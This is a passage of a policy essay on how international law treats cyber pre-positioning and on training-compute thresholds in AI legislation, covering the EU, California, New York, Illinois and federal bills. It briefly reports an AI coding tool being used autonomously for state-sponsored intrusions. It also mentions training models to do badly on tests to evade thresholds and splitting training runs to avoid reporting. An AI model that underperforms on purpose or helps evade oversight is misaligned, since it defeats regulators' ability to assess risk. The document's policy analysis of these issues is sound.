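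Security specialists call this pre-positioning. Hurel and Mott distinguish it from espionage because the intruder aims to keep access rather than take data. They list Chinese activity in the American communications, transport, energy and water sectors, and Russian activity in the United States and allied countries. They also cite reports that the United States has placed offensive tools in Russia's power grid. If those reports are right, several of the governments best placed to demand a ban would have to give up their own access to other countries' systems.

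An intruder could spend three years in a water company's network while customers still get clean water. The operation is highly invasive, but that alone does not make it a use of force, and the only measurable harm may be the cost of removing the intruder. If the intruder sends a command that contaminates the supply, the operation may become a use of force within minutes, although nearly all the work took place years earlier.

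Governments disagree about whether planting access in a foreign system is unlawful. The American view, as Visek restated it, is that remote operations with minimal or no effects do not automatically break international law. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether merely placing malware in a foreign system violates sovereignty. The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a state unlawful. Austria said in 2024 that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting "logic bombs" (code that does damage when a set condition is met) as a preventive measure. Since a lawful act needs no justification, Just Security infers that Austria probably regards the planting itself as a violation.

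Even if Austria is right, a breach of sovereignty does not entitle the victim state to use force. The victim can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force meant to make the other state stop. Two other parts of the law, corresponding to Rules 70 and 73 of the second Tallinn Manual, deal with harm that has not happened yet.

Rule 70 concerns threats, which Article 2(4) prohibits along with the use of force. Hollis and van Benthem (2021), writing in Lawfare, explain that the threatened act must itself be an unlawful use of force, so a threat of trade sanctions does not qualify. The threat must be credible but need not be explicit. An international inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia looked for shows of force that were unusual, suspiciously timed and easy to connect to a foreign-policy message.

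Hollis and van Benthem think some intrusions could meet a test of this kind. The access that lets someone spy on a water filtration plant may also let them sabotage it. Unlike troops holding manoeuvres on their own side of the border, malware is already inside the victim's territory. Lawyers have tended to treat such intrusions only as espionage, which in Hollis and van Benthem's view leaves Article 2(4)'s ban on threats of force almost unused.

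The main objection to treating pre-positioning as a threat of force is that a threat has to be communicated. Skingsley (2024), in *Cyber-rattling*, concludes that it is unlikely to qualify because it does not convey a precise enough message. Government statements mostly support her conclusion. Finland requires a threat to be "sufficiently precise and directed against another State". Japan generally understands a threat as a state indicating that it will use force unless another state gives in to its demands, and an intruder who spends five years trying to stay hidden makes no demands.

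If a government lets another country discover its access to the power grid during a dispute, and its diplomats then mention how fragile the electricity supply is, the case for calling that access a threat becomes much stronger. But the rule would then cover intruders that reveal their access and miss those that stay hidden, which are probably more dangerous. Proving a threat would give the victim a stronger legal complaint and perhaps grounds for countermeasures, but a threat alone does not trigger the right of self-defence.

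Rule 73 goes further by allowing a state to use force against an imminent armed attack. The traditional standard comes from an American letter of 1842, which required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts thought this unworkable for attacks that can arrive in a fraction of a second. They preferred to ask whether the attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and whether the victim will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now.

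Australia has adopted that approach. France accepts self-defence against an attack that is about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner", but not against one that is merely possible. The African Union calls the whole question controversial and favours a restrictive reading of the Charter.

The commentary to Rule 73 distinguishes logic bombs from malware that waits for a command. Planting a logic bomb can already make an attack imminent if the conditions that set it off are likely to occur. The experts compared this to laying mines in a shipping lane. If the malware waits for a command, gaining the ability to attack later is not enough to meet the standard. The intruder must also have decided to attack, and the victim must have reached the point where it has to act or lose its chance to defend itself.

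Volt Typhoon, as American agencies describe it, is like malware that waits for a command. Its access is meant for a crisis that may never come, and nobody outside the Chinese government could say whether the government has decided to use that access. Until it decides to, no attack is imminent. After that, the victim might have only minutes to act, and it would need to know about a decision that the attacker has good reason to hide.

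The requirement that force be necessary also makes it hard to justify acting early. A water company that has found the malware can usually remove it, so its government does not need to use force. Until the company finds the malware, it has no evidence of an intrusion. The argument for acting early is strongest when investigators have found the same intruder in 50 networks, suspect that it is in 200 more, and see a military crisis beginning.

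The rules on threats and imminence might therefore apply in the last days before an attack or after an attempt at blackmail, but they offer little help in the years between the intrusion and either event. Hurel and Mott find that governments mostly respond to pre-positioning by naming the culprit, issuing advisories and patching the networks. These measures do not stop the intruder from looking for another way in.

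### Operations that use AI

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Anthropic's coding tool to break into companies and government agencies with very little human supervision. The AI found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. This was a striking change in method, but the effects test depends only on an operation's results, and the result Anthropic described was espionage.

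AI makes more difference when an operation causes serious harm, because lawyers then have to ask what the attacker could have expected. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants discussed malware that rewrites its own code without human help, which may make its effects harder to foresee. Some participants thought existing law was enough because AI would increase the scale of cyber operations without changing the range of possible effects. Others thought the technology was moving too fast to be confident of that. Most of the discussion concerned the conduct of wars already under way, so it bears only indirectly on when an operation counts as force.

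Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, separates two questions about causation. One is whether the harm would have happened without the operation. The other is whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. AI complicates both because a system may behave in ways its operators did not plan and cannot explain.

He answers that the legal test should be what was reasonably foreseeable at the time of deployment. Stuxnet spread well beyond its target, which he regards as a foreseeable risk of releasing such malware. By the same reasoning, a state that releases an AI system without adequate testing should be responsible for harm that follows from its predictable behaviour, even if nobody intended it. Only a very unusual interference by someone else might break the chain of causation. This is partly an argument about what the law should be, and few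 governments have said whether they accept it. If governments accepted it, lawyers judging the effects of an operation would also have to examine how carefully the attacker had tested the system before using it.

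## How do AI laws use training compute as a trigger?

Under an effects test, a government may have to wait for harm before it can act. Legislators have mostly wanted to act earlier, and they most often use training compute as the trigger, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations in American laws and is 10^25 in the European Union's.

### Counting the operations

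For most language models, the estimate takes one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula counts only that fraction.)

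Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. European law presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses a "systemic risk", while California's law on frontier models doesn't apply to it.

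Someone who doesn't know a model's parameter and token counts can estimate its training compute from the hardware used. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At the chip's rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, those hours would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the American threshold. But chips in a large training run spend a lot of time waiting for data or for each other, and the true total was about 35 percent of that figure. Outsiders therefore need to know how efficiently the chips ran. A cloud company that knows only how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, could wrongly conclude that this model exceeded the threshold.

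There is also some disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper is the fullest defence of compute thresholds, note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They would count only pre-training, the main large training run. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, usually added about 1 percent to the total in 2024, and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical. Yet they also cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, so counting only pre-training may miss large gains in capability. Developers have since spent much more compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the 1 percent figure looks dated.

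Legislators have mostly chosen to count more than the compute used in the initial training run. A recital to the EU's AI Act counts compute used for everything intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's law also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### The American order and the European presumption

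President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, brought the 10^26 figure into American policy. A company training, or planning to train, a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about the training run. It also had to describe how it protected the model's weights (the learned parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. These duties did not stop a company from training or releasing a model.

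The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These models are small compared with chatbots, but their subject matter is closer to the design of pathogens. Another threshold applied to computing clusters and was set at a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

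President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's later law has no equivalent to the order's biological threshold. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes a model trained only on genomes, whatever its size.

The EU's AI Act instead uses training compute as evidence of capability. A general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This capability threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the threshold, but its developer can contest that presumption.

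Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

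The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These criteria let the EU reach a small dangerous model, but only if the Commission finds out about it.

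Once a model is in the category, its developer must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

The two parts of the European test are in some tension because the definition moves with the most advanced models, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, which it can do without new legislation. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate that would take the largest models from 10^25 to 10^27 in a little over three years. A developer whose model had only just crossed 10^25 would then have a fairly good argument that it doesn't match the most advanced models, although the Commission could answer that a smaller model may have caught up through better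 training methods.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler support using compute partly because developers know it before training and can count it, and because outsiders can check it. Two of their other reasons are relevant to how the laws turned out.

Training compute is hard to game. A developer can stay under a test-score threshold by training a model to do badly on the test, but staying under a compute threshold usually means training a weaker model, which also tends to lower the risk. Heim and Koessler distinguish gaming from progress in algorithms, which gradually lets all developers do more with less compute and isn't a tactic one company uses to evade regulation.

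Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small developers, such as university laboratories and young companies, without the law having to define "small". At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 10^26 operations take about 80 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $160 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour.

Training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is, and Heim and Koessler want it used only as a first filter before capability tests. The filter is meant to show regulators the models most likely to matter and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, but only if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. They judged that the US executive order and the EU AI Act mostly used compute as they recommend.

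### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature tried to impose heavier duties at the same threshold. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that it also placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

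Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computations or "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system. It would have imposed strict standards on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small model making critical decisions.

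*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, answered him the following month. It agrees that compute is a crude proxy and that no government should use compute alone to decide whether a model may be released. But someone still has to choose which models to test. If the law dropped the compute threshold and relied on direct measurements of dangerous capabilities, every new model would need an expensive evaluation, including thousands that obviously couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Many start-ups couldn't afford that, though the largest companies could.

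The Transformer article proposes a threshold between the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and the amount expected for its successor. Companies would test every model above the threshold. If the new generation proved harmless, legislators would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The method suits dangers that don't exist yet and will probably appear first in the largest models. The article acknowledges that the method doesn't address problems that small models already cause, such as racial bias or fake sexual images of real people.

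I think neither side fully met the other's argument.

Newsom objected partly to the duties, which went well beyond what a first filter is supposed to trigger. The defenders were right that a law can't use "actual risks" to choose which models to test, because nobody knows the risks until the tests are done. Their answer on small specialised models was weaker. Transformer concedes that testing everything might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, and argues only that it would be too burdensome.

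### Three state laws

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but mostly changed the consequences of crossing it. Any developer over the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The law has applied since January 2026. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

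The revenue threshold is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay for compliance and is unrelated to how dangerous its model is. This leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell is subject only to the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by their spending on compute. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, setting the threshold for coverage at 10^26 training operations and the threshold for fuller duties at $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect in January 2027.

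Illinois followed with SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes it as having the same transparency requirements as the other two laws, plus outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. It applies only to the largest developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states that had enacted such laws by August 2026.

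### The federal bills

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold, but ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers can at least look up a threshold such as 10^26 operations, whatever its faults.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, combined compute with revenue thresholds of $50 million and $500 million, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. A laboratory with no revenue would have had no obligations, however large its models. But the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, sets no minimum revenue for its lowest tier, which covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

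The higher tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the duties for each tier. All developers above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers must also have a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the government. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that this top tier contains roughly five companies.

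The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in these areas, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

How the bill counts training compute could matter more than where it sets the threshold. It counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a start-up that downloads another company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and briefly fine-tunes it would have a frontier model of its own. The sponsors may not intend that, and regulators could rule it out. The European Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

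The bill would let the official in charge raise the threshold but never lower it. It requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet such advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 7 × 10^25 and no longer be covered, even though it was just as capable. Heim and Koessler saw arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. The reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold and that experience may show models just above it are harmless. The Canary Institute wants the official to be able to lower the threshold but not raise it. Allowing changes in both directions would fit the arguments better than either version.

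| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions | What crossing triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Notice to government, security details, test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | None | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Over $100m in compute | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, limits on release | Vetoed 2024 |
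| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500m revenue for fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; then safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500m revenue for fuller duties | Similar to SB 53 | Effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Largest developers only | Similar to SB 53, plus outside audits | Enacted 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and spending for higher tiers | Reports; then framework and audit; then continuous assessment | In House committee, September 2026 |
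| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | Over $500m AI revenue or $1bn research spending | Framework, risk reports, outside evaluation, security | Proposal |

### The dispute over 10^25

The proposal in the last row of the table caused a public argument in late 2026. Anthropic had supported California's law, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations, but *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed a lower federal threshold. It would cover developers that used more than 10^25 operations to train their models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic said that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. It wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

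In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, responded the next day in an X post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

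David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that compliance has fixed costs that rich laboratories can absorb but smaller rivals can't, so a rule presented as a safety measure would protect the leading companies.

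Anthropic does not appear to have answered him on the number itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reproduces a spokesperson's statement defending the draft as a whole as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had responded to the broader charge in August, when Sacks and others accused the company of wanting regulation that would entrench it. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

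Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer an extraordinary amount of compute. At Meta's 2024 efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Newer chips should make it cheaper. His objection would be strong if compute were the only condition.

But the June framework also has the money test. A start-up that spends $16 million on a training run and earns $30 million a year is far below both figures. The spokesperson said the October bill represented the framework's proposals, which suggests that the bill kept the test. If it did, the bill would exempt most start-ups, and in one respect it would be less strict for them than the FRONTIER Act, whose lowest tier has no revenue floor. If the test was missing or much weaker, Sacks's warning would be fair.

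The companies most affected would be established ones that train models well behind the best. A software firm with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme. These are heavy duties to base on a crude measure, and they fit poorly with Heim and Koessler's advice that compute alone should trigger mainly notification and testing. The framework could address this by giving such a firm a way out of these duties, as the AI Act does, once tests showed that its model posed little risk.

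Safety advocates attacked the same draft from the opposite side, mainly because it would make a dangerous model hard to block. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws because it found the wording "not precise enough".

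## Does training compute still track what AI models can do?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some that used considerably less compute than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, adds that he thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. A developer can therefore build some of the world's most capable models without reaching the compute threshold that California's law uses to identify them.

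McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no full account of how Anthropic counts compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he did clarify that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That rules out the explanation that Anthropic had simply moved compute from pre-training to a later stage. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used for an older model that Anthropic kept improving, or for a bigger model that wrote some of the training data.

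"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes outside estimates of training runs, replied in the same thread that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 models and is now considering about a quarter of that. He is unsure partly because it isn't clear which kind of operation to count. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, usually about twice as fast, on less precise 8-bit numbers, and the American statutes count both kinds equally.

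In a note Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

One of the main arguments for compute thresholds is that outsiders can check how much compute was used to train a model, but so far they mostly haven't. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the American, European and British regimes all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could already support a rough check. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely. For now, a careful outsider's estimate for one of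 the most closely watched AI companies can be wrong by a factor of four, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

### The same ability for less compute

Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. They remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data, so training wastes less compute. They also change the model's design. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, activates only a few of its parts for each token, so it can hold more knowledge without a matching rise in training compute.

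Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. An ability that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023 then takes this much in 2026:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below even the European line of 10^25. The result depends a good deal on the rate:

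| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 in 2023 | Time until the ability falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1 × 10^23 | 1 year |

The tenfold row has some support. Ball (2024) pointed out in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that 18 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did, takes about 7 × 10^23. The compute needed to reach those benchmark scores therefore fell about thirtyfold in a year and a half, or roughly tenfold a year. But small models often do better on benchmarks than in general use, so this probably overstates how fast the compute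 needed for broad ability is falling.

A single rate of progress may also not hold at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, mixture of experts is worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, a rate that a leading laboratory measures on its own models will overstate progress for a small group with few chips. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle how large the effect is.

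The rate of progress may also change. McCandlish expects it to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. If that happens, a legislature that set its compute threshold by extending the trend of the last three years will have set it too high.

How much this matters depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. Nesov's reply is less alarming than the original post. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, the new methods would still require about 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successor. So the US threshold might still cover a new model of that strength, though only just, and another threefold improvement would put such a model below the threshold. Participants in the LessWrong thread worry more about international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would publish advances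 in algorithms, assuming inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. That becomes harder as dangerous models need less compute, because inspectors have to find more clusters.

### What the training total leaves out

With distillation, most of the relevant compute belongs to a different model. Suppose a large "teacher" model that uses 400 billion parameters on each token writes 500 billion tokens of worked answers. Writing takes only two of training's six operations per parameter per token, so the answers cost:

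2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

Training a "student" with 8 billion parameters on those answers adds:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is about 4.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the European threshold, even though it includes the compute used to generate the training data. Neither sum includes the training of the teacher model, which might have taken 10^26 operations or more.

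*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, lists other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one. Quantization stores the parameters less precisely, and pruning deletes the ones that matter least. Sparse upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts without training from scratch. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature dropped that clause in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording. The clause was the only provision in the three state laws aimed directly at this gap, although it would have been hard to enforce against a company that hid which model it had distilled.

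Fine-tuning also means that a model no longer has one obvious finishing date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of training compute thresholds for the European Commission's research service, note that developers update their models so often that it is increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. They recommend counting by default all compute that directly changes the parameters of the model a company deploys. This makes the total more accurate but no better as a measure of ability. Fine-tuning can still improve a model by far more than its share of the compute suggests, and giving a finished model a search engine or a way to run code can make it more capable without adding to the total.

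Training compute excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. This is probably the gap that grew fastest after legislators chose their thresholds. A "reasoning" model writes out long intermediate work before it replies, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^16. The longer reply uses a hundred times as much computation and is often much better on hard problems in mathematics or programming, even though the model's training compute is the same.

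OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this commercially important. Ball thought that neither of the two versions then available would probably have met SB 1047's definition, although the bill was meant to cover the next generation of leading models. Users can also decide how much inference compute to buy long after training ends. So the training total indicates, at best, what a model can do with a particular amount of inference compute, and the statutes don't specify that amount.

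### Too many models as well as too few

A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper and investment grows, ordinary models cross a line that once covered only a handful. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models to project how future releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted how many would exceed each compute threshold. Epoch AI published its own projection a month later in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

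| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| Epoch AI, by 2026 | | 10 |
| Epoch AI, by 2027 | | About 30 |
| Epoch AI, by 2030 | | Over 200 |

Kumar and Manning's figures are medians. The two forecasts for 2026 differ by more than a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from measuring at different points in the year.

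No reliable public count exists for late 2026, so it is hard to say which is closer. Epoch AI finds candidates for its list of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold partly by looking for benchmark scores that match or beat those of models known to be above it. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates the compute indirectly. Searching by score made sense when scores and compute rose together. But an unusually efficient model will look like one with a large training run, and this is the case in which a regulator most needs the true number.

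McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outside counts of models above 10^26 have been too high, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the growth forecasts are wrong. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. If growth comes close to that, 10^26 will be an ordinary amount. The threshold can then cover a couple of hundred models, many of them with unremarkable capabilities, and still miss a capable distilled model.

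### Hooker's critique two years on

Much of this was predictable. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published an essay arguing that compute thresholds were a poor way to govern risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the essay for policymakers. Cohere sells language models and so had a commercial interest in the argument, but it can be checked against what happened.

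Her central claim was that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and changing, so more and more models well below a threshold could outperform models above it. Her evidence was that small models on a public leaderboard kept matching larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The parameter counts somewhat overstate the gap in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the usual formula, Falcon took about five times as much compute. That is still a large gap, and her prediction has held. McCandlish's statement is the best evidence for it so far, since it concerns leading models and comes from a company that knows how much compute it used.

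The primer also complained that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, so the rules might overlook immediate risks. That objection failed almost at once. Epoch AI treats the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra as known to exceed 10^25 operations, and all three were out by early 2024. A model crossed the 10^26 threshold seven months after the primer appeared.

Cohere also warned that developers might game the thresholds. No developer is publicly known to have shrunk a training run to avoid regulation, but it would be difficult to tell if one had, because every developer already wants to use less compute to save money. Ball described a way to evade rules that make cloud companies report large customers. A developer could split one training run among several data centres, perhaps as few as three or four, so that no single facility supplies enough compute to have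 to report it. This wouldn't change the total that counts under the law for the model, but it would make that total easier to hide.

Compute still matters. McCandlish himself called it an important foundation of AI development. Erben and colleagues accept that its link with capability has weakened, but they still judged compute the best proxy available before deployment because the alternatives did worse on the qualities a regulator needs.

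### Harm from small systems

Some critics object to the aim of compute rules. Van der Geest (2025) argues in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that these rules direct attention towards large models and away from small systems that already hurt people. Her main example is the Dutch tax agency, which looked for benefits fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that needed very little computation. The algorithm took account of attributes such as dual nationality and income. The agency wrongly pursued families for debts, some parents lost custody of their children, and some of those accused killed themselves.

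A compute threshold low enough to catch that algorithm would be unworkable, since it would also catch most of the software in the country. The usual reply is that laws on frontier models have a different purpose. California's legislature wrote SB 53 for events that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Center for Data Innovation says discrimination and surveillance belong to a separate layer of law that depends on how people use a system, and points to rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California.

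That reply correctly describes what the statutes are for. A law on reactor safety isn't defective because it does nothing about car crashes. But the reply is a complete answer only where the other layer exists and works, and part of van der Geest's complaint is that legislators have limited time and spend it on the wrong layer. She would still keep compute as one input among many, alongside capability tests and assessments of real-world impact.

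### Moving the line or replacing it

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He said Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If that is true, the change would burden Anthropic as well as the rivals that David Sacks was worried about.

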